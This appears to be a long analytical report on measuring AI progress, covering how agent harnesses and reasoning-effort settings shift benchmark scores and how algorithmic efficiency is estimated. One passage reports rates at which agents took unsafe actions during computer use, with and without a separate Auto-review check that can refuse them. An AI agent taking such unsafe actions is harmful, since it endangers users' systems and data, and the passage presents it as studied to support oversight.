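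A second measure, from OpenRouter, gives a similar result. OpenRouter classifies each customer's access key as agentic, human or mixed, and EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that the agentic share was 8 per cent a year earlier. But the classification depends partly on how often a key calls tools, so this is not independent confirmation. The Codex study is better evidence because it covers a different group of users. Its number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who are not software developers.

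### Following one test of ability

The original OSWorld has 369 tasks, and the median task takes a person about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 per cent on the OSWorld-Verified version. The test is therefore nearly saturated, and its short tasks are weak evidence about office work.

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks with a median length of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and react to an email that arrives while it is working. XLANG Lab ran several models with a limit of 500 steps and measured both the share of tasks completed fully and the average partial credit. It let the Claude models take one action per step in some runs and several in others.

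| Model | Actions per step | Fully completed | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% |

With one action per step, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 4.6 points more than Opus 4.7. Allowing Opus 4.7 several actions per step raised its score by 4.3 points, almost as much as switching to the newer model. Each difference is about five tasks, so chance could matter. But if an analyst compared Opus 4.7 with one action per step to Opus 4.8 with several, they would find a gain of 6.7 points and might credit all of it to the model.

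The rate of full completion fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24 per cent of tasks under 45 minutes, but none of the models that XLANG Lab plotted completed a task longer than 163 minutes. Accumulating errors could produce this pattern. If an agent makes an uncorrected mistake in one step out of 200, it gets through 300 steps without such a mistake only 22 per cent of the time (0.995³⁰⁰). The agents spent less than 7 per cent of their effort on recovering from and repairing mistakes.

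In September 2026, OpenAI reported 72.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Set beside the 20.6 per cent from June, this looks like a huge improvement in less than three months, but the two figures measure different things. The June figure is the share of tasks completed fully, and Astra's is a partial score. *RSIAgent* (2026), which describes another agent tested on OSWorld 2.0, gives the formulas:

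partial = 100 × Σᵢ sᵢ / N

binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

where sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks. An agent that earned 90 per cent of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 90 and a binary score of zero. Astra's 72.6 per cent is therefore compatible with any full-completion rate from zero to 72.6 per cent.

The tasks were different too. XLANG Lab ran all 108 tasks in the 24 June release, while OpenAI ran only the 82 tasks in the 8 August release that work without internet access, so even the partial scores of 54.8 and 72.6 per cent are not strictly comparable.

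Scores on the same offline tasks allow a fairer comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, scored 65.7 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2. Astra scored 6.9 points higher than Sol, and OpenAI estimates that it also took less time, about 40 minutes per task compared with 75 for Sol.

### One model, two scores

The harness has a much larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

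The Standard harness is the same for all developers and has few features, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations to save space. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, so the rows below give a cleaner comparison.

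| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to OpenAI's adds 36 points to Astra's score. Astra with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's harness beats Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

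OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness used in July deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

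Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for Sol. TNW, which had published the comparison itself, later noted that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The apparent gain of 92.1 points combines two changes:

92.1 = (62.7 − 7.8) + (99.9 − 62.7) = 54.9 + 37.2

The first term is the gain from the new model with the harness unchanged. The second comes from the new harness and the small effect of the different reasoning setting. This split depends on the order of the changes. Giving Sol the new harness first and then replacing the model would probably produce different terms, and calculating them would require Sol's score with that harness on the same games. OpenAI's harness added 25 points for Sol on the public games, so its value appears to vary from model to model.

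Older models may also be able to achieve some of these gains. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, reports a score of 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16 per cent on the leaderboard. This is a vendor's claim about its own product. If it is correct, better software brought an existing model to the same level as Astra, and someone reading a chart of the best score for each release date would attribute that progress to the wrong model.

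ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the fairer result. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that models face the same conditions, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. OpenAI objects that deleting a model's reasoning creates conditions OpenAI's customers never encounter. Both arguments are sound, but forecasting progress in models requires a fixed harness, while forecasting what customers will be able to do requires the best harness available at each date. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

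### What moves into the model and what stays outside

Developers can train a model to do some of the work that a harness did before. OpenAI's harness, for example, includes Auto-review, which checks an agent's proposed actions and can refuse them. On OpenAI's internal benchmark of unsafe behaviour during computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases without Auto-review and 4.3 per cent with it. Astra misbehaved in 2.4 per cent of cases without Auto-review, a lower rate than Sol's with it. If this benchmark is a good guide, the model itself now avoids much of the unsafe behaviour that Auto-review had prevented.

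OpenAI has kept Auto-review anyway, and it still lowers Astra's rate to 1.8 per cent. A separate check is useful because it can catch an action that the model wrongly treats as safe. For the same reason, control over passwords and permissions will probably remain outside the model.

Memory has also stayed outside the model. Codex used to replace a long history with a summary. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental system in which the model writes notes and chooses what to search for in the full text of earlier context windows. The harness stores both the notes and the text. Keeping months of work in ordinary files takes far less of the processor's memory than keeping it in a KV cache, so this arrangement is likely to last until context windows become much longer and cheaper.

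Tool calling is very likely to persist through the next few generations, since agents now account for so much of what customers buy. How developers will divide the work between model and harness is less predictable. A company that has built its own planning, memory or safety software should expect to retest it with each new model, because a component that helped the old model may add little to the next one or even hinder it.

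## Adjustable reasoning effort

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on its reasoning effort as well as its harness. Customers can set the effort in most leading models, so comparisons between generations can be misleading if they omit the effort level.

### How models learned to reason at length

Most models can spend more computation on a hard question only by writing more before they answer. The written steps also help because the model can attend to them later.

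In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason this way without being asked. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 per cent of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Accuracy rose smoothly with the logarithm of the computation used in training and in answering, so further gains required multiplying that computation.

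OpenAI did not publish its method, but DeepSeek described a working one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The training questions have answers that software can check, such as a number or a program that must pass tests. For each question the model writes 16 responses. Each response i receives a reward rᵢ, and training reinforces it according to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong one has −0.58. The reasoning itself is not graded, apart from a small check on its format.

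DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, entirely this way. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, and its responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. When DeepSeek doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and response length both jumped. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added supervised examples and a reward for using one language in the final R1.

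Length alone does not produce this improvement. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports that rewarding a small vision model directly for longer responses made them substantially longer but left accuracy about the same.

### Ways to control the effort

The simplest way to control reasoning effort is to stop the model when it reaches a limit on reasoning tokens and tell it to answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Qwen3 could answer from unfinished reasoning without being explicitly trained to do so. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra to do this by cutting example reasoning at random points and keeping the original answers, according to Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*. The drawback of a token limit is that the user has to guess how many tokens a question needs.

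A second control switches reasoning on or off. Alibaba fine-tuned Qwen3 on both examples with reasoning and examples with an empty reasoning section. To turn reasoning off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning section. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) gives results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in both modes.

| Test | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Average tokens, off | Average tokens, on |
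|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.2% | 92.0% | 1,004 | 4,680 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.7% | 61.7% | 4,636 | 11,596 |

Scores rose by 41 points on AIME with two and a half times as many tokens, but by only 10 points on MATH500, the easier test, with almost five times as many.

Turning reasoning off can give different results from leaving it on with a limit of zero tokens. In tests of Qwen3.8-27B and several Gemma models on images and video, *S1Arena-MM* (2026) found accuracy 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the zero-token limit than with reasoning off. The prompts differed slightly, and the models had probably learned to answer directly only after the "off" prompt.

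Effort labels such as "low" and "high" influence how many tokens a model generates without setting an exact number. OpenAI's gpt-oss takes its label from a line in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The label works because the model was trained to respond to it, and the same line would have little effect on a model without that training. Developers can train on examples of the desired length for each label, or penalize tokens more heavily at low effort during reinforcement learning.

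DeepSeek took the second approach with V4.1-Flash, which has an effort scale from 1 to 100. The formula in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) subtracts a length penalty from the reward:

penalty = min(C, k(b) · ℓ/L), where k(b) = k₀ · e^(−(b − b₀)/τ)

Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L a reference length, C the maximum penalty and b the effort. The lowest effort used in training is b₀, k₀ is the penalty rate at that effort, and τ sets how quickly the rate falls as effort rises. If τ is 25 and a response with 10,000 reasoning tokens receives a penalty of 0.5 at effort 25, the same response receives a penalty of 0.18 at effort 50, 0.07 at 75 and 0.025 at 100. Training compares each response only with others at the same effort, so low-effort responses are not measured against longer, more accurate ones.

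DeepSeek chose an exponential penalty because the value of further reasoning tends to shrink. If the gain from one more token falls off as e^(−ℓ/s), the best length is where that gain equals the penalty for the token. Solving for ℓ gives

ℓ* = constant + (s/τ)(b − b₀)

so each step on the effort scale adds about the same number of tokens. The value of s depends on the problem. Between efforts 25 and 100, V4.1-Flash added an average of about 90 tokens per step on AIME 2026 and 760 on the much harder MathArena Apex. DeepSeek describes the formula as a local approximation, since an effort instruction can also change how the model approaches a problem.

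Moonshot used a stricter rule for Kimi K3. On simple checkable tasks, a response that exceeds its token budget gets a reward of −1, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. Moonshot trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

The model or a separate router could also choose the effort automatically. GPT-5 had an Auto mode, but Raschka considers it "more miss than hit" and could no longer find it in the menu in 2026. He expects effort to remain an explicit setting in the near future, although the harness may increasingly choose it. Research on automatic choice continues, and *HRBench* (2026) includes a method that trains the model itself to decide whether to reason.

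### ThinkDial and e1

Commercial developers rarely publish enough detail for others to repeat their training. *ThinkDial* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a recipe for low, medium and high reasoning modes, based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

They began with complete reasoning examples for high mode and cut them to about half their length for medium and a quarter for low. A model then wrote a new answer for each shortened example, and the researchers kept only coherent examples with correct answers. Next came 95 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning in high mode, to reach the best possible accuracy before any shortening. A final 40 steps used the reward

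R = correctness + α(0.5 − (ℓ − ℓmin)/(ℓmax − ℓmin)) + leak term

where ℓmin and ℓmax are the shortest and longest responses in the group, and α is 0 for high mode, 0.5 for medium and 1 for low. If correct responses range from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the shortest one earns a full point more than the longest in low mode, half a point more in medium and nothing extra in high. Wrong responses cannot earn a bonus for being short.

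The model had learned to shorten its reasoning section and continue reasoning in the answer, which increased the total number of tokens. To prevent this, the leak term subtracted half a point if the answer contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and added half a point if it did not.

He et al. report that medium mode uses 50 per cent fewer tokens with less than a 10 per cent loss of performance, and low mode uses 75 per cent fewer with less than a 15 per cent loss. Their detailed scores do not fully support this for hard problems. In both modes, the score is the average of the percentage of the best model's accuracy that remains and the percentage of tokens saved. The reported figures would therefore give a score of at least 70 in medium mode, (90 + 50)/2, and 80 in low mode, (85 + 75)/2.

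| Test | Low (target 80) | Medium (target 70) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 63.4 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.1 | 70.2 |

If low mode did save 75 per cent of the tokens on AIME 2024, it kept only about 52 per cent of the accuracy. Medium mode came close to its target on both AIME tests. The training still helped, because the best model scored only 47.1 in low mode and 40.5 in medium on AIME 2024 when its reasoning was simply cut off.

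Kleinman, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *e1*, made effort relative to the difficulty of each question. Their prompts ask the model to spend, for example, 30 per cent effort. A response earns a reward only if it is correct and

ℓ < r · 2.5 · (average length of correct responses to this question)

where r is the requested effort. If correct responses average 4,000 tokens, the limit at 30 per cent effort is 3,000. On an easy question with an average of 400, it is 300. As the model finds shorter solutions, the average falls and so does the limit, which keeps up the pressure to be concise. One small version spent only about 20 per cent of its tokens on the easier half of the problems.

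At equal accuracy on mathematics, e1 used 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens than the model it started from. The average saving shrank as model size increased, from 3.4-fold at 1.5 billion parameters to 2-fold at 32 billion, so frontier models may save less. Even at full effort, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 3 points below its starting model on MATH500. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU, two tests outside mathematics, e1 used far fewer tokens but was less accurate than the original. It was trained only on mathematics problems, and some of the reasoning it learned to skip may have been useful in other subjects.

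### Effort settings across generations

OpenAI tested o1 at a maximum-effort setting, and in 2025 its o3-mini offered three effort levels. Anthropic first used token budgets to control extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its later models also accept named effort levels. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models each had about five or six effort settings. Thinking Machines' Inkling model uses a continuous value instead of named levels.

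The table shows the settings that a hosting company lists in T-Systems' *Reasoning*, and those for Inkling from Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*.

| Model | Settings | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None, minimal, low, medium, high | High |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None, minimal, low, medium, high | Medium |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low, medium, high | Medium |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None, low, medium, high, xhigh | Medium |
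| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low, medium, high, xhigh | Medium |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Not listed |
| GLM-5.3 | None, high, max | Max |
| Inkling | Any value from 0 to just under 1 | 0.9 |

Adjustable effort has lasted through several generations, but the number of settings does not follow a trend. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash have fewer settings than their predecessors on this platform. Defaults also change, so a customer who never adjusts the setting can get a different amount of reasoning after an upgrade.

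The listed effort levels may not match what the models can do. T-Systems accepts seven active levels for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, while DeepSeek's own service has three. GLM-5.3 accepts "none" as a setting but still reasons.

The labels are not comparable between models either. "Low" means 50 on DeepSeek's 100-point scale and 0.3 on Inkling's scale, and neither number is a quantity of tokens. Labels that do stand for token budgets also differ widely. *HRBench* compares one method that sets low, medium and high at 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 tokens with another that sets them at 128, 512 and 2,048, so "high" in the second method allows half as many tokens as "medium" in the first.

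At the same effort setting, a model can use very different numbers of tokens on different tasks. At maximum effort, V4.1-Flash generated an average of 11,400 tokens per problem on AIME 2026 and 86,100 on MathArena Apex. Comparisons between models should therefore match them by measured tokens or cost per task.

### Qwen's return to a single model

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3 in April 2025 as a series of models that could each answer with or without reasoning. In July the team announced that it had "decided to stop using hybrid thinking mode" (quoted in Nebius, 2025) and began releasing separate reasoning and non-reasoning models. It said that training them separately would give the best quality.

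An independent test supports the complaint about quality. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that the largest hybrid Qwen3, with reasoning off, did worse on office-type agent tasks than the older and smaller Qwen2.5 72B. The separate non-reasoning version from July topped the benchmark's ranking.

This does not prove that combining the modes caused the problem, because the July models also had three more months of development. *Path-Lock Expert*, which gives each mode its own part of the network, tests this more directly on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Without reasoning, separation nearly doubled the AIME score, from 20.7 to 40 per cent, but slightly lowered the MATH500 score. It also slightly lowered the AIME score with reasoning. The study did not test the same extra training without separation, so some of the AIME gain may come from the training.

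The split did not last. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests models from Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7 with reasoning both on and off, and Qwen3.8 27B has several effort levels. Alibaba abandoned a feature and brought it back within a few generations. The interface also changed. A keyword in the prompt could turn off reasoning in Qwen3, but T-Systems warns that it no longer works in Qwen3.6.

### What an added point costs

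DeepSeek published scores for V4.1-Flash at different effort levels. The last column below shows the extra tokens used per point gained, as a percentage of token use at effort 25.

| Test | Score at effort 25 | Score at effort 100 | Tokens used at 100 compared with 25 | Extra tokens per added point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena Apex | 25.3% | 65.6% | 3.0 times | 5% |
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% | About 2.5 times | 16% |
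| DeepSWE, software tasks | 66.0% | 74.2% | About 2.5 times | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 82.4% | 90.6% | About 2.5 times | 18% |

On MathArena Apex, the model wrote 57,000 more tokens per problem at high effort and gained 40.3 percentage points, or about 1,400 tokens per point. At an illustrative price of $1 per million output tokens, each additional problem solved cost about 14 cents. The average cost per solved problem rose slightly, from 11.5 to 13.1 cents. High effort is reasonable value on these problems if a correct answer is worth more than 14 cents.

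The gains vary across effort levels, which the averages don't show. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, efforts of 60 to 80 achieve most of the maximum accuracy with less than half the tokens. The final increase to 100 makes agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for only marginal gains.

Using a larger model is an alternative to raising the reasoning effort. Raschka describes results from the testing company Artificial Analysis for the three sizes of GPT-5.6, in which a smaller model at high effort sometimes matches a larger one at lower effort. Which option is cheaper depends on the task and the price per token.

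### When more reasoning does not help

Extra effort did not lower V4.1-Flash's accuracy on any of the eight reasoning tests. With coding agents, token use rose with every increase in effort, but accuracy levelled off or dipped at intermediate settings in most combinations of harness and test. With OpenAI's harness, GPT-6 Astra also did slightly worse on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort than at high effort, though a difference that small may be due to chance.

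A count of errors can make reasoning look more harmful than it is. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested Qwen-3.8-Flash in a cooperative game in which teams must take the right actions on a bomb. The 216 games at each setting ended as follows.

| Reasoning | Success | Wrong action | Time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 44 | 97 | 75 |
| Up to 4,096 tokens | 66 | 109 | 41 |

Wrong actions increased, but mainly because fewer teams ran out of time. Among games that ended in a success or a wrong action, the success rate rose from 31 to 38 per cent. Without a token limit, 59.7 per cent of all games succeeded, so a short budget lost most of the benefit. However, the number of teams that never acted also rose without the limit, from 36 to 51, which would matter in a task where a late answer is useless.

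Reasoning also helps less with some kinds of work. In blind comparisons, people preferred o1-preview's responses to GPT-4o's for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. In *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* (July 2025), Willison found that the reasoning model drew a worse pelican on a bicycle than its non-reasoning counterpart, even though it planned each part of the picture. That is only one drawing, but it is a reason to test a setting on the actual task before paying for it.

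### Token use from one generation to the next

Developers have good reasons to shorten reasoning and effective methods for doing so. Moonshot alternated between training with and without a token budget, and applied the budget only to problems the model already solved fairly reliably. According to Raschka, this reduced Kimi K2 Thinking's token use by 25 to 30 per cent with little change in scores. Moonshot then used the method for K2.5.

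However, newer models do not always write less. When Alibaba updated its largest Qwen3 model in July 2025, it reported better reasoning but also an "increased thinking length" (FriendliAI, *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507*). Developers can use greater efficiency to cut costs or to let the model reason longer on harder problems.

A comparison of average tokens per answer cannot separate these effects. Separating them requires giving both generations the same tasks and measuring how many tokens each needs to reach the same accuracy. The evidence from Moonshot and e1 shows that training can lower that number for a given model, but not that it falls at a steady rate across generations. Astra takes less time per task than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0, which suggests that it needs fewer tokens, but faster hardware or tools could explain part of the difference.

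Reasoning and some control over its length are very likely to persist because they let developers serve easy and hard requests with one model. The names, defaults and number of settings will probably keep changing. A company budgeting for its next model should run a sample of its own tasks at two or three effort levels and record the tokens and accuracy at each, because the old model's setting may not give the same balance on the new one.

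## Less training computation for the same performance

A new model can outperform its predecessor because its developer used more computation in training, or because the developer had better methods and data. Algorithmic efficiency measures the contribution of methods and data. It is the fall in computation needed for a fixed level of performance, with hardware held constant. Researchers often express it through effective compute:

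effective compute = A(t) × C, where A(t) = gᵗ

Here C is the number of operations used in training, A is an efficiency factor that starts at 1, t is the time in years and g is the yearly gain. If g is 3, A reaches 9 after two years. A developer can then match an old model with a ninth of the computation, or use the old amount to train a model that would previously have needed nine times as much. Some studies instead report that the computation needed for the same performance halves every h months, which corresponds to g = 2^(12/h).

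The factor g applies only to training. The price customers pay for a given capability also depends on the cost of running the trained model, so it can fall at a different rate.

### Estimates from released models

One way to estimate g is to fit an equation to many released models and attribute to efficiency any improvement that training computation does not explain. Epoch AI did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), using 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and measuring performance by how well each model predicted text. The computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

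The true uncertainty is larger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the same study's range as 1.5-fold to 64-fold after a data update. Computation and methods improved together during those years, so their effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, and Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls the objection potentially devastating.

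Ho and his colleagues used a different approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the December 2025 paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They placed 179 models on one capability scale and related each model's score s to its training computation:

s = k · ln C + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with computation when methods and data stay the same. The term b is higher for models with better methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

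To find k, Epoch AI needed models that differ in size but share a training recipe. Only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models, had enough data, with four models each. The average k was 0.168 and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the training computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on which family is used, as the table shows.

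| Family used to find k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

Epoch AI was more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Other reasonable choices also changed the estimate. Estimating k from all models with known computation gave 2.7-fold a year, while a single regression on computation and release date gave about 20-fold.

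### Why followers improve faster than leaders

Another method is to pick a score, find the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and track how fast that minimum falls. This measures catch-up progress, or how quickly other developers can match an existing model, but not how much more efficiently the leading developer can train its next model.

Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of computation to train the first model that reaches a certain score. A year later, better methods have made training three times as efficient, so the developer could reach the same score with about 333 units. A follower could use even less computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the first model's answers. If distillation reduces the computation by another factor of five, the follower needs about 67 units, and the measured catch-up rate is 15-fold. The leader's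 efficiency improves only threefold, because it has no stronger model to learn from when it tries to set a new record.

The follower's 67 units also don't include the 1,000 units used to train the teacher. If the first developer had wasted half its computation, the catch-up rate would have been 15-fold even with a distillation gain of only 2.5.

The fastest estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines Epoch AI's computation estimates with scores from Artificial Analysis for models released from 2023 to 2025. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall per year in the training computation needed, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. After considering other studies, the team expected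 about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

The full version of the post gives yearly gains for 12 capability levels, ranging from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest comes from six models released within seven months, and such short periods can produce absurd yearly rates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that monthly gain continued for a year, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

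Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B inflated the result, since both are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient methods. MIRI removed the two models and still got 16-fold for the median and 44-fold for the weighted average, and Shah withdrew that claim. His other objections stand. Later models may be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models move some of the computation from training to use. Shah still agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress.

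DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. Shah predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 3 × 10²³ operations, a 13-fold reduction. His 80 per cent interval implies a reduction between 4-fold and 63-fold. A fair check of the forecast has to use the 2025 edition of the index.

### Retraining old designs

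In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to identify the changes behind the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

In ablations on a small transformer, researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the parameters. Most of the modern components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the main type of language model before transformers, which processes text one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size memory. All the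 improvements together, including the switch from LSTMs, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so combining the gains reported in individual papers can exaggerate progress.

Adding published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenisers raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

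The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match the transformer at a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much at a lower loss. But a transformer without the newer components improved with scale at almost the same rate as a modern one.

The growing gap follows from the shape of the loss curves. For each design, the loss above an unavoidable minimum falls roughly as a power of computation:

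L − L₀ = a · C^(−α)

If α is larger for the transformer (α_T) than for the LSTM (α_L), the extra computation the LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C operations grows in proportion to

C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

The other change that mattered more at scale corrected how developers divide training compute between parameters and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al.) recommended spending relatively little of a larger budget on more data. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan's rule wastes little compute on small models, but the waste increases with the budget.

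Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these effects to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The gains multiply, so the last column gives each gain's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Grows with computation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | Yes | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | Yes | 16% |
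| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | No | 12% |

The total efficiency gain is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of Epoch AI's figure. At 10¹⁶ operations, it might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years.

### What scale dependence does to a yearly rate

These results undermine the formula A(t) = gᵗ, in which efficiency depends only on the date. The training computation, C, of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^0.35, it increases 4.1^0.35-fold, or about 1.6-fold, a year even without new inventions. That roughly matches the 63 per cent a year that Gundlach and colleagues calculate. If computation grew twofold a year, the advantage would grow about 1.3-fold a year, and if computation stopped growing, so would the advantage.

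The measured rate also depends on the model chosen for comparison. The efficiency advantage of a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers over LSTMs grows by 63 per cent a year. Its advantage over dense transformers stays at twofold, so the yearly gain by that measure is zero. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how an old reference model can make one past invention look like a steady flow of new ones.

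Some of the historical gains in efficiency required spending on training, so a forecaster who multiplies growth in computation by a fixed efficiency gain based on the historical rate will overestimate progress if that spending slows.

However, this argument extrapolates a long way, from LSTM experiments that used less than 10¹⁷ operations to a 2023 budget about five orders of magnitude larger. Researchers have also spent far more time tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the curves might still bend at larger sizes.

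Scale also cannot explain all recent progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI compared models trained with about the same computation at different dates. Later models were better at every computation budget examined, with a median gain of 0.4 capability units a year, compared with 0.55 for the best models overall. Each comparison used only 3 to 10 models, so the size of the gain is uncertain. GPT-5, for example, scored higher than GPT-4.5 by about one year's worth of frontier progress, although Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that it used less training computation.

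### Evidence from training contests

The NanoGPT speedrun provides cleaner evidence about new methods at a fixed scale. Since 2024, participants have competed to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million active parameters, to a set loss as fast as possible. They all use the same data and eight NVIDIA H100 processors, and every record comes with its code and training curve.

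In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach asked Claude to assign each record in the contest to a category and spot-checked the results. Changes to the architecture contributed most. Nearly all of the time saved came from using fewer operations, so counting operations captures most of the progress. Software that ran the same operations faster gave only about a 1.1-fold speedup, but the starting code was already well optimised.

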